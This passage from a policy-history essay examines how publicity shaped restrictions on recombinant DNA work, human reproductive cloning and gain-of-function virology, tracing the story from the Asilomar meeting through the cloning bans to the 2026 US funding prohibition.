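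Yi's research makes that last omission look worse. Berg knew about Stanford's patent application before the meeting and worried that publicity about it would disrupt the discussion of safety. One of Cohen's co-authors asked him about the patent at Asilomar, and Cohen refused to discuss it. Most participants therefore debated the technique's future without knowing that Stanford had applied to patent it.

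In *Taking responsibility*, an essay for the fiftieth anniversary, Hurlbut (2025) extends the criticism to everything that followed. Hurlbut argues that Asilomar's real legacy was a model in which scientists govern themselves and the public is expected to trust them. The essay grants that this may protect scientific autonomy in the short run, but argues that it has eventually bred distrust. Other anniversary work questions the story's focus on a few Americans. In *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025) show that the European Molecular Biology Organization helped shape guidelines in both the United States and Europe.

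The organisers reply that a broader meeting would have failed. Berg and Baltimore both told Grace that Asilomar succeeded because it kept to questions that scientists could answer, and that the same approach would not work for a subject like stem cell research, where the disagreement is not scientific. The meeting nearly broke down over containment alone, so they may well be right that it could not also have settled eugenics in four days. Walters calls the narrow guest list a detail, and points out that the NIH's committee met in public, published its records and later added more outsiders.

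The Cambridge board is good evidence that outsiders could have taken part in the discussion of safety. Its members were not specialists in the field, but they handled the technical questions and in about six months arrived at rules that differed only slightly from the NIH's. They also set aside the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering as beyond their remit, just as Baltimore had done, so adding citizens did not by itself widen the agenda.

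Hurlbut's claim about distrust is harder to check. When the Genetics Institute came to Somerville in 1981, a local alderman asked how residents were supposed to feel about something that had frightened scientists five years before. But in Cambridge, where residents had already debated the research and got an ordinance, nobody came to the 1982 hearings to oppose Biogen's expansion. By then the company was promising jobs and tax revenue. Vellucci privately told the head of the Genetics Institute that he wanted the firm in Cambridge but would "roast" him at the public hearing on its move there.

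## Human reproductive cloning, 1997 to 2005: announcements that brought prohibitions

Unlike Berg and his colleagues, who led the field they warned about, the people who announced that they would clone a child were mostly outsiders: a physicist without a laboratory, two fertility specialists, and a company whose founder led a religious sect that believes extraterrestrials created life on Earth. None of them produced evidence of a cloned child. Many governments prohibited reproductive cloning anyway. The US Congress argued about it for a decade without prohibiting it.

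The table lists each announcement with the American response and whatever was already in progress. Most of the dates come from *Cloning* (Wright, 2004), a chronology for members of Congress.

| Publicity | American response | Already in progress |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February 1997: news of Dolly the sheep | 4 March 1997: President Clinton bars federal money for cloning people | Limits on funding embryo research since 1994 |
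| 6 January 1998: Richard Seed's plan to clone people | 10 January: Clinton calls for a ban; 11 February: the Senate declines to take one up | Several bills from 1997, none passed |
| December 2000 and January 2001: two teams announce plans, one led by Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos | 31 July 2001: the House passes a ban | The unresolved dispute of 1998 |
| 25 November 2001: Advanced Cell Technology claims the first cloned human embryos | Early December: the Senate puts off a six-month moratorium | The House ban, waiting in the Senate |
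| 27 December 2002: Clonaid claims a birth | 27 February 2003: the House passes a ban again | A nearly identical bill from 2001 |

Since something was in progress every time, publicity can at most explain the timing or the strength of what officials did next.

### Dolly and the funding bar

Ian Wilmut's group at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh had cloned a sheep and did not want to clone a person. The day after the news broke, President Clinton asked his bioethics commission to study cloning. Eight days later, he barred federal agencies from paying for human cloning. In *Remarks Announcing the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings*, Clinton (1997) said that his staff had found loopholes in the existing restrictions and cited the cloning of the sheep as his reason for acting, an unusually direct link between publicity and restriction.

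But the order changed little. Clinton had told the NIH in 1994 not to pay for creating embryos for research, and since 1996 Congress had barred the NIH's parent department from funding most embryo research. Clinton wrote in the order that these limits did not explicitly cover embryos meant for implantation, or agencies outside that department. He told reporters that, as far as he knew, nobody was attempting human cloning with government money. He could only ask private laboratories to hold off.

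In June 1997 the commission advised that any law against human cloning should be temporary, according to the Human Genome Project. Clinton sent Congress a bill to prohibit human cloning for at least five years. Seachrist, who covered Washington for the trade newsletter BioWorld, reported that no member of either chamber had agreed to sponsor the bill by the following January. A permanent ban that Representative Vernon Ehlers introduced in March 1997 had also stalled. Ten months after Dolly was announced, the United States had barred funding for human cloning but had not passed a law against it.

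### Richard Seed

Seed was a Chicago physicist who in the 1980s had worked on moving fertilised eggs from one woman to another. On 5 December 1997 he told a symposium on reproductive technology that he intended to clone people. Neither the White House nor Congress seems to have noticed. On 6 January 1998 National Public Radio broadcast a report about him, and by 10 January Clinton was devoting his entire weekly radio address to cloning. Seed's plan had not changed in that month, so the broadcast must have made the difference. (Wright dates it to 7 January, when the newspapers took it up, but the Center for Genetics and Society and Clinton's published papers both give the sixth.)

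The broadcast itself gave reasons to doubt Seed. Palca, in *Excerpts from Palca's Report*, told listeners that Seed did not have the money, a firm commitment from any doctor, or a couple willing to try. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientist Announces Plans for the First Human Clone* reported his claim that eight people had volunteered, along with the doubts of acquaintances who thought him eccentric. Politicians were reacting to the idea of human cloning much more than to anything Seed was likely to do.

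Opponents of cloning welcomed Seed. Ehlers called him "an inadvertent ally" in Salon's *The man who would be god* (1998). Times Higher Education wrote that Seed had ended the political quibbling "by making legislation a necessity", but this proved wrong. On 20 January the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it already had authority over human cloning, as a form of cell or gene therapy, and would take legal action against anyone who tried it without approval. On 5 February Republican senators introduced a bill for a permanent ban that would "stop [Seed] in his tracks", as Senator Bill Frist put it in *Ethics in the public eye*. On 11 February the bill received 42 of the 60 votes it needed to reach the floor.

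Seed's publicity probably led the Senate to vote that month, and it also helps explain why the bill lost. Its sponsors were in such a hurry that they skipped the usual committee hearings, and Senator Dianne Feinstein complained that a bill less than a week old did not define its critical terms, according to the Congressional Record's *Human Cloning Prohibition Act* (1998). Strom Thurmond, a conservative Republican who called copying a human being immoral, refused to support it for the same reason. He first wanted to know whether it would block treatments for diabetes, which his daughter had.

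### The European protocol

Six days after the Seed broadcast, nineteen European countries signed the first binding international ban on human cloning. Laurance (1998) reports in *Human rights convention embraces ban on cloning* that European leaders had agreed on the text at a summit the previous October. The Council of Europe's *Draft Additional Protocol to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997) was in print before most people had heard of Seed. At most, his publicity drew more attention to the signing.

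Dolly is a much better explanation for the protocol. The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental body that then had 40 members, described the protocol as a response to the threat that followed the Roslin experiments. The Council's new convention on biomedicine was also a convenient place for the ban, because it had opened for signature that April and already prohibited creating embryos for research.

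The drafters avoided the argument over research cloning that later deadlocked Congress. The protocol prohibits creating "a human being genetically identical to another human being, whether living or dead". It leaves each country to define "human being", according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol* (1998), and takes no position on cloning cells for medical research. A government that counts an embryo as a human being can therefore read the protocol as a ban on research cloning, but other governments need not. Germany found this too weak because its own law forbade all research on human embryos, so it did not sign. Britain could not sign because it had not joined the parent convention.

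Evidence that cloning is safe would not lift this ban, because the stated objections are that cloning lets one person predetermine another's genes and treats the child as an instrument. The explanatory report rejects in advance the defence that a particular clone might not be treated as an instrument. The protocol came into force in March 2001.

### Antinori, Zavos and the gap in British law

Antinori, who ran a fertility clinic in Rome, and Zavos, who was at the University of Kentucky, proposed to clone children for infertile couples. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003* credits the two teams' announcements with starting the second round of American bills. The dates fit this account. A House subcommittee held a hearing in March 2001, the FDA wrote to researchers the same month to repeat its claim of authority, and members introduced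 bills in April.

Neither man showed that he had succeeded. In April 2002 Antinori claimed that three women were pregnant with clones, but Zavos, by then his former partner, disputed this. In January 2004 Zavos said he had put a cloned embryo into a woman, and two weeks later said the pregnancy had failed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning* (2006).

Antinori's publicity may have had its clearest effect in Britain, although officials there did not mention it. In 1998 the health department had told Laurance's newspaper that British law already prohibited reproductive cloning. The Pro-Life Alliance, an anti-abortion group, challenged this in court and won on 15 November 2001, an embarrassing ruling that led to the 2001 Act. The campaign group Human Genetics Alert (2001) responded that day that Antinori "could start his cloning work in Britain today". The Christian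 Science Monitor's *Britain rushes to close legal loophole on human cloning* reported that the government feared doctors like him. Ministers introduced a bill on 21 November, and the House of Commons took it through every stage on 29 November, according to the Department of Health.

The ruling created the gap, but if nobody had wanted to use it, the government could have waited for its appeal. According to Hansard (2002), the appeal succeeded on 18 January 2002, so the courts closed the gap themselves about nine weeks after opening it, but by then the Act was already law. The Act banned only implantation, so research cloning stayed legal under licence, and a team at Newcastle received permission for it in August 2004.

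### Advanced Cell Technology and Clonaid

Advanced Cell Technology, a Massachusetts company, was trying to produce stem cells rather than babies. Its researchers put nuclei from adult cells into 19 eggs. Seven began to divide, but none got past six cells. The company announced its results four days after Britain's bill, so the announcement cannot have prompted the bill.

The company's announcement gave new urgency to people in Washington who already wanted a ban. Supporters of the House bill had been saying since the summer that researchers were talking about cloning embryos, according to National Journal's *House Approves Ban on Human Cloning* (2001). Senator Sam Brownback now asked for an immediate six-month moratorium on both reproductive and research cloning. His allies attached it to a bill on railway workers' pensions, along with a plan to drill for oil in an Arctic wildlife refuge.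 One of them, Rick Santorum, conceded that the combination had driven supporters away, according to California Healthline's *Senate Votes To Delay Human Cloning Debate Until January*. The majority leader had already promised a vote for early 2002, as Baptist Press reported, but the Senate never held it. President Bush set up a bioethics council three days after the announcement, but he had promised in August to do so.

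Clonaid made a more sensational claim but had even less effect. On 27 December 2002 its director announced that an American woman had given birth to her own clone, a girl called Eve, and promised genetic tests that never appeared. Johnson (2003), in *Human Cloning*, expected the story to rekindle the debate in Congress. The House passed a ban exactly two months later, but it had passed essentially the same bill in July 2001, and the share of voting members in favour fell from 62 percent to 61. Sponsors would probably have brought the bill back in the new Congress anyway.

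### Why Congress never passed a ban

Senator Connie Mack told his colleagues in 1998, "We are all against human cloning," and then urged them to vote against a ban. In the 2001 House debate, every member opposed reproductive cloning, according to the Women's Congressional Policy Institute's *House Votes to Ban Human Cloning*, but they disagreed about research cloning. Bills backed by Republican leaders would have made it a crime to create a cloned human embryo for any purpose. The rival bills, mostly from Democrats, would have prohibited only attempts to produce a child from one.

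| Date | Chamber | Proposal | Vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February 1998 | Senate | Take up a ban on both kinds of cloning | 42–54 | Failed; needed 60 |
| 31 July 2001 | House | Prohibit reproductive cloning only, for ten years | 178–249 | Failed |
| 31 July 2001 | House | Prohibit both kinds | 265–162 | Passed; no Senate vote |
| 27 February 2003 | House | Prohibit reproductive cloning only | 174–231 | Failed |
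| 27 February 2003 | House | Prohibit both kinds | 241–155 | Passed; no Senate vote |
| 6 June 2007 | House | Prohibit reproductive cloning only | 204–213 | Failed; needed two-thirds |

(Wright gives the House vote of July 2001 as 256–162. The roll call in Voteview's *107th Congress > House > Vote 302* (2001) has 265.)

Feinstein opened the debate by arguing that nuclear transfer could help doctors overcome the rejection of transplanted tissue. Senator Christopher Bond, who sponsored the 1998 ban, made a practical argument as well as a moral one. He said that once laboratories were making cloned embryos, implanting one would be simple and the government could not police it. His point about enforcement was serious in the United States, which had no system for licensing private laboratories or fertility clinics. Britain had such a system, so it could permit research cloning while prohibiting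 cloned births.

Each side preferred no law to the other side's bill. Anti-abortion groups opposed the narrower Senate bill as strongly as they supported Bond's, according to the Guttmacher Institute. They believed that a law allowing scientists to make cloned embryos but not implant them amounted to an order to destroy the embryos. The biotechnology industry officially supported the narrower bill but made no effort to pass it after Bond's failed, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. In 2007, Representative Dave Weldon, who sponsored the broad ban in the House, said of the narrower one that "half a loaf is worse" than none, according to SpaceDaily's *US House Defeats Cloning Bill*. Only 14 of the 196 Republicans who voted in the House that year supported a ban on reproductive cloning alone, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 439*. In 2001, 200 House Republicans had voted to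 prohibit both kinds of cloning.

The Center blames the deadlock on abortion politics and the industry's strong lobby. The industry could help defeat a bill it disliked, but it had little reason to stop the narrower bill, so the disagreement over embryos was probably the larger obstacle.

Expert advice did not break the deadlock. In January 2002 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended an enforceable ban on reproductive cloning, with a review after five years, and said that research cloning should continue. Bush's bioethics council unanimously opposed reproductive cloning but could not agree on why. On research cloning, the members seemed to favour going ahead, by nine to eight. Then two of the nine, who had no ethical objection to the research, sided with members who thought it wrong, to allow more time for discussion, and the council recommended a four-year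 moratorium by ten to seven.

State legislatures could act more easily because each could decide for itself whether to allow research cloning. By April 2006, thirteen states prohibited reproductive cloning, according to the Congressional Research Service. Six of them (Arkansas, Indiana, Iowa, Michigan and the Dakotas) also prohibited research cloning, while California and New Jersey expressly permitted it. Arizona and Missouri had addressed only the use of public money, and Louisiana had let its ban expire in 2003.

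### Disowning the announcers

Scientists dissociated themselves from Seed within days. Sean Tipton of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine told Salon that nobody yet knew how to clone a person, and that researchers should first succeed reliably in sheep and then in other primates. According to Time, Wilmut pointed out that Dolly had taken 277 attempts and that a quarter of his lambs had died within days of birth. Some scientists blamed Seed for starting a panic that could damage their own work.

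They had a good political reason to disown him. If no serious scientist wanted to clone a child, Congress could prohibit it without hindering research and had no excuse for a broader law. But the same argument made even the narrower law look unnecessary. Senator Edward Kennedy, who co-sponsored it, told the Senate that "no reputable scientist wants to clone human beings" and that there was no need to act at once. By 2001 the reproductive medicine society and the biotechnology industry were saying that the FDA's authority made legislation unnecessary. Some legal scholars doubted that the agency had this authority, because it depended on treating a cloned embryo as a drug.

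Research cloning did escape a federal ban, but I doubt that disowning Seed had much to do with it.

Patients' appeals seem to have had more influence. Mack listed the cancers in his family, including his own, and cited letters from 71 patient groups and scientific organisations. Feinstein had another from 27 Nobel laureates. Seachrist reported that the head of the industry's trade association called the 1998 Senate vote "a substantial victory". The scientists lost twice in the House. The American Society for Cell Biology (ASCB) objected that the 2001 bill would even keep out treatments developed abroad with the technique, but the House passed it anyway. Research cloning escaped a federal ban because the Senate did not vote, though it still could not get federal money.

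Disowning outsiders also did not protect researchers from misconduct by insiders. In 2004 and 2005 Hwang Woo Suk of Seoul National University reported in *Science* that his team had derived stem cells from cloned human embryos. Unlike Seed, he had a laboratory, co-authors and a journal that published his work. By January 2006 his university had found that both results were fabricated.

### The United Nations declaration

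In December 2001 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to consider a treaty against reproductive cloning, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* (2002). Governments then had the same argument as Congress and settled on a non-binding declaration, which the Assembly adopted on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Another 36 members were absent, according to The Washington Times (2005), so fewer than half of the 191 members voted for it. The newspaper also reported that the United States had worked for the declaration behind the scenes.

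The declaration asks governments to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life, according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005). Bush welcomed this as a condemnation of all human cloning. But a government that considers research cloning compatible with both can read the declaration as permitting it. Times Higher Education's *UN resolution against human cloning lacks political weight, say opponents* (2005) reports that opponents thought the divided vote had deprived the text of political weight. The committee had set out to consider a treaty against reproductive cloning alone, but no such treaty followed.

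### The law now

Countries have continued to join the European ban long after the announcers dropped out of the news. Turkey ratified the protocol in November 2017 (Council of Europe, *Chart of signatures and ratifications*, 2019). By November 2025, 31 countries had ratified the parent convention (Council of Europe, *Chart of signatures and ratifications*, 2025). Britain and Germany had not, though both prohibit reproductive cloning under their own laws. Britain has since repealed the 2001 Act, but only because a broader rule in its embryo legislation replaced it. Australia's 2002 prohibition remains, and China's new crime of implanting edited embryos also covers cloned ones, although the scandal that preceded it did not involve cloning.

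The United States still has no federal law against reproductive cloning. A privately funded attempt would face state law in some places, and the FDA claims authority over such attempts nationwide.

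## Gain-of-function virology, 2011 to 2026: from pauses to a funding ban

The two teams that altered H5N1 bird flu in 2011 had real results, unlike the would-be cloners, and the NIH had helped fund their work.

### The ferret experiments

Ron Fouchier led one team, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but there were only roughly a thousand human cases in two decades, and people almost never pass it on. Each team altered the virus until it could travel through the air from one ferret to another. Flu researchers use ferrets because they catch and spread flu much as people do. The teams wanted to know whether bird flu could cause a human pandemic and what health officials should watch for. According to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost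 the Gain-of-Function Debate*, these were the first experiments to show that the virus could become transmissible between mammals.

Fouchier described his result at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011, before any journal had published it. In November the magazine *Science* quoted him as saying his virus was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and newspapers around the world repeated the phrase. Fouchier wanted to publish in full and, unlike Berg in 1974, did not ask anyone to stop their research.

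Kawaoka said much less in public, but his paper got the same official treatment. A government panel already had both manuscripts when *Science* quoted Fouchier, so his phrase did not start the review, though it probably explains much of the public alarm.

### The request to withhold details and the 2012 pause

The panel was the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the government had set up in 2004, after the anthrax attacks of 2001, to advise on research that terrorists might misuse. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals report the findings in general terms and leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. David Relman, a microbiologist on the board, later said the aim was to alert the world to the possibility without publishing the exact mutations.

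Having a board with this job made a difference. About ten years earlier, before such a board existed, two Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive for mice accidentally made mousepox more lethal. They published the result, and no government halted this kind of research.

On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced in a letter that they would stop this kind of experiment for 60 days. They defended its safety and value, and acknowledged that governments needed time to decide what to do. The following month Fouchier told a meeting in Washington that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it, and that the press had therefore exaggerated the danger. He was poorly placed to reassure people because he had earlier called it one of the most dangerous viruses anyone could make.

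After examining revised manuscripts, the advisory board recommended publishing both, Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Francis Collins, the NIH director, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the experiments, supported the decision. Relman dissented because he thought the risks of publication outweighed the scientific norm of openness. *Nature* and *Science* published the papers in May and June.

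The 60-day pause lasted a year. Researchers ended it in January 2013, according to Yandell in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, and in February the US government released two documents with new rules for work on H5N1 and other pathogens. One was a draft that became final in September 2014. It required federally funded scientists working with any of 15 dangerous pathogens to alert their institutions to possible misuse. The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released* credits the bird-flu virus with bringing the issue "to the fore". Publicity most clearly affected restrictions in these first three years. The pause was the researchers' own response to the controversy over their papers, and the new rules addressed the same fear of misuse. The government did not prohibit the experiments and paid for more of them.

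### Accidents and the 2014 funding pause

In June 2014 a safety lapse at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta exposed researchers to anthrax. In July the CDC disclosed that it had sent samples contaminated with H5N1 to an Agriculture Department laboratory. The same month, workers found forgotten smallpox samples in a cardboard box on the NIH campus. On 17 October the White House paused new federal funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS while experts assessed the risks and benefits. Its announcement referred to the recent accidents. It also asked researchers who already had funding for such work to stop voluntarily.

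None of the accidents involved an altered virus, and similar accidents had happened before. They explain why the government acted in 2014, but an anthrax accident doesn't explain why it stopped experiments on flu. Other scientists made that connection in July, when a group that included the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard, cited the accidents in a public statement and asked for a halt to the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had assessed the risks. Three months later the White House did roughly what they had asked. Kawaoka had published another contentious flu study in June, so fresh publicity may also have contributed.

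The critics therefore had a proposal ready when the accidents made officials willing to listen. But they had organised largely in response to the 2011 experiments. Without those experiments, the accidents might have led only to better inventories and training.

Scientists disagreed over how the assessment should measure risks and benefits. Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby had estimated that a year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic. At the higher figure, if a pandemic killed 2 million people, each year of work would cause an average of 2,000 deaths. Fouchier told Lipsitch at a 2015 workshop, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense." Three other defenders of the research, Arturo Casadevall, Don Howard and Michael Imperiale, wanted the assessment to count the benefits to basic knowledge,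 though these were almost impossible to quantify. They thought those benefits might justify more risk.

### The 2017 framework

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the NIH's parent department, ended the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review. If the NIH judged that a project could be "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, it had to send the proposal to a departmental panel. The panel could approve the project, ask for changes or advise against it. The funding agency still made the final decision.

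The panel does not seem to have rejected any projects. The New Atlantis reports that two pre-pause projects resumed, and that a third received approval with modifications before its funding went to alternative approaches.

The nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance held an NIH grant for coronavirus research and passed some of the work to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. This research continued through the 2014 pause, and the panel never reviewed it. The virologist Ralph Baric has suggested that the experiments fell outside the rules because the virus had already adapted to human receptors, so they did not count as gain-of-function. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, says the work was gain-of-function research and should have gone to the panel. In either case, the NIH decided which of its own projects to send for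 outside review, and after 2020 that looked very bad.

### Covid-19, Boston University and the 2024 policy

Early in 2020 a group of scientists said in *The Lancet* that the evidence overwhelmingly pointed to a natural origin for the new coronavirus. By the spring of 2021 the possibility of a laboratory leak was taken seriously enough that the White House ordered an investigation, which was inconclusive. Mainstream scientific opinion still favours a natural origin, but several federal agencies, including the CIA, have judged a leak more likely, with low or moderate confidence.

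In October 2022, scientists at Boston University posted a paper about a hybrid of two Covid variants that had killed 80 percent of the mice infected with it. Tabloids reported that the university had created a deadly new strain. The university replied that the original strain had killed all the mice in the same test, so the hybrid was less dangerous. An NIH official complained that the researchers had not cleared the work with her institute, whose grants had supported them. The university said it had paid for the experiments itself and that its safety committee and the city's health commission had approved them.

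The Boston team had published in the ordinary way, without an announcement, so the uproar shows how much more closely the public was watching by then. The next round of regulation had begun before the uproar, when HHS asked the advisory board early that year to resume a review of the rules. Congress ordered its own review late in 2022, and the board reported in March 2023.

The resulting policy, released in May 2024, combined the rules on misuse with those on enhanced pathogens and was due to take effect a year later. It was narrower than a proposal from the year before. The pandemic and concerns about US-funded studies in Wuhan prompted the policy, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Lipsitch gave it an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but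 regretted that the public would not get details of risky projects. That July he, Inglesby and Anita Cicero argued in the *New York Times* that it would do much to improve oversight, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *New policy would boost oversight of risky research* (2024).

Thirteen years after the ferret experiments, the government had rules that several prominent critics could support and that still let most of the research go ahead.

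### Executive Order 14292

In May 2025, the month the new rules were due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It adopted a broader definition of "dangerous gain-of-function research", ended federal funding for this research in countries of concern such as China, and suspended funding elsewhere until the White House could write a permanent policy. Jay Bhattacharya, the new NIH director, said at the signing that "the public can say 'no, don't take this risk.'"

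The NIH refused new grants for such work two days later and began suspending existing ones in the summer. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) led a protest by 40 organisations, and ASM (2025) objected that the suspensions included research "long recognized as essential to public health". The molecular biologist Richard Ebright, who had praised the order, also complained, because the list of 40 suspended projects contained almost no virology. He accused NIH staff of shielding the riskiest work by failing to report it, though he inferred this from the list.

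The White House missed its 2 September 2025 deadline for the permanent policy by almost eleven months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who advised the NIH on the policy until August, told Britschgi that officials had been arguing over how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds.

### The policy of July 2026

The U.S. government released its policy, dated 20 July 2026, on 28 July. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. However, the policy bars only government funding, and according to a footnote, stopping privately funded work would require legislation.

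The forbidden category has two parts, according to the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). First, the research must seek, achieve or have a "substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
- making it resist treatment or evade detection
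- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

Second, the research must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a serious loss to agriculture. Earlier rules focused on listed pathogens or those with pandemic potential, but the new rules apply to any microbe or toxin that can cause harm.

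| Category | What it covers | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Work that meets both parts of the definition | Prohibited |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research | Work that "could potentially" produce one of the seven outcomes and cause serious harm | Allowed if an independent review body is satisfied that it falls outside the first category |
| Research involving countries or entities of concern | Life science research in listed countries, or elsewhere abroad by listed institutions or people | Prohibited |
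| Other risky international research | Work that could threaten health or security, in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed after an assessment of the risk and of the institution |

Scientists may still develop vaccines, drugs and diagnostics, and collaborate with most foreign colleagues. Purely computational research remains eligible for funding unless it involves an entity of concern. The review body can speed up its work in a declared emergency or when a project is critical to national security. But a university that takes any federal money for life sciences must check all its research in the field, including privately funded work, and report each year anything in the first two categories.

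The policy has no single effective date. Counting from 20 July, agencies had 90 days (to 18 October) to set up the review body and 120 days (to 17 November) to issue guidance, and institutions had 180 days (to 16 January 2027) to create their own review committees. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the implementation date. According to the NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the projects that the NIH flagged in 2025 remain paused until the guidance and the review body both exist. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a compliance list that mentions notices as late as 16 November, still described the projects as paused and told institutions to keep watching for guidance.

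Violators can lose their current federal funding immediately and become ineligible for new life science funding for up to five years. The government can treat a researcher's violation as the employer's too. A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly meets the definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours, and can be punished for failing to recognise that it meets the definition. The policy also makes compliance "material" to payment under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government, so falsely declaring compliance could lead to a lawsuit.

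### Vague rules and preparedness

Microbiologists objected within a day. ASM (2026) supported strong oversight but called the definitions broad, the penalty high and the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research "ambiguous as written". The line is unclear because the policy bars federal funding for projects with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome but allows it, after review, for projects with only the potential for one, which it defines as a "non-trivial likelihood". Applicants therefore have to decide whether a risk is substantial or only non-trivial, with five years of funding at stake.

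Some people who had wanted stricter rules were also uneasy. Lipsitch, by then at Stanford, said the policy could be carried out in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the government meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious disease. A longer version of the *Science* report, published in Chinese as Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), includes her point that researchers do experiments because they cannot always predict the results.

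In *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology told its members what the policy required and when, but took no side.

HHS presented the same breadth as a strength, because the rules now depend on an experiment's possible consequences rather than "a limited list of pathogens". This argument has some merit, since a list would have missed the Australian mousepox experiment and the old definitions did miss the Wuhan grant. According to Huxiu, Bhattacharya also argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer evaluate their own work. This addresses the main weakness of the 2017 framework, although the agencies will set up the new body and still make the final decision.

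Virologists also complain that the policy will leave the country less prepared for an outbreak. ASM does not name a vaccine or drug in its statement that depended on the forbidden kind of experiment, and critics had long doubted that such work helps to predict pandemics. They also thought that researchers could often learn as much from weakened viruses or isolated viral parts. The NIH's record since 2025 gives the societies better evidence. About half of the projects it suspended that summer concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Others studied antibodies without using the pathogen directly. The new policy keeps much of the wording that led to those suspensions, so its effect will depend heavily on the agencies' guidance.

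Officials have also restricted research that is not gain-of-function. In October 2026 the NIH revived a network for studying emerging diseases but barred it from looking for new viruses in wildlife, which researchers said conflicted with the network's mission, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026).

### What produced the funding ban

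The 2011 announcements can explain the 2012 pause much better than they can explain the 2026 ban. After the pause, the rules tightened gradually for more than a decade, ending in a compromise that left most research eligible for funding. Policy then changed abruptly after one election.

The dispute over the origin of Covid-19 best explains the change, although HHS did not mention Covid-19 when it announced the policy. Bhattacharya and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had both asserted that gain-of-function research created the virus, according to Britschgi, and they then ran the two agencies most concerned. The ban does not depend on the leak theory being true because, as The New Atlantis argues, the pandemic showed everyone how much harm a leak could do, and nobody has been able to rule one out.

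Suspicion about Wuhan had already contributed to the much milder 2024 policy under President Biden. If Trump had lost the November 2024 election, that policy would probably have taken effect, and Ebright and others would still be asking for a ban. The election therefore explains why a ban came in 2025 and 2026, after the suspicion had made one thinkable.

Scientific critics influenced the ban's content more than its timing. Since 2014 they had argued that officials should assess the danger of an experiment before it began and that agencies should not judge their own grants. The policy adopts both ideas. Laboratory accidents contributed little after 2014, unless the Covid-19 pandemic began with one.

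Fouchier's publicity probably played a small, indirect part. "Gain of function" is a term from policy debates more than from the laboratory. The ferret experiments made it the name of a controversy, so politicians already had a label when they looked for research to blame for a pandemic. But even if Fouchier had kept quiet, his paper and Kawaoka's would still have alarmed the advisory board, and suspicion of the Wuhan laboratory would still have arisen in 2020.

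### Did virologists lose by arguing among themselves?

The New Atlantis argues that the virologists lost because they debated risks and benefits with other experts, in journals and at government workshops, and never made a forceful case to the public, whose taxes paid for the work and whose lives it might endanger. Most Americans had not heard of gain-of-function research before the pandemic. Both sides treated the dispute as one that risk assessment could settle, but the real question was how much danger a society should accept for the sake of knowledge. In this view, a wider debate would have meant giving up some experiments but might have produced rules that lasted.

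The public and the press did have some access to the debate, though. Fouchier talked to reporters in 2011, Collins and Fauci defended the research in the *Washington Post* that December, and the advisory board discussed the rules at open meetings. The virologists lacked public support, and it is not obvious that they could have won it. They would have had to persuade people to accept a small chance of a catastrophe in return for knowledge that might help in a future outbreak. If the public had heard this argument in 2015, it could easily have asked for a ban sooner.

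The essay is more convincing about what happened once the pandemic began. Many people suspected scientists of protecting their own field, and the early certainty of the *Lancet* letter increased that suspicion. Imperiale and Casadevall, two of the research's best-known advocates, conceded in August 2020 that their opponents' central argument had "proved correct in the sense that the world was unprepared for COVID-19". But they were addressing fellow scientists, and by then politicians of both parties had taken up the question.

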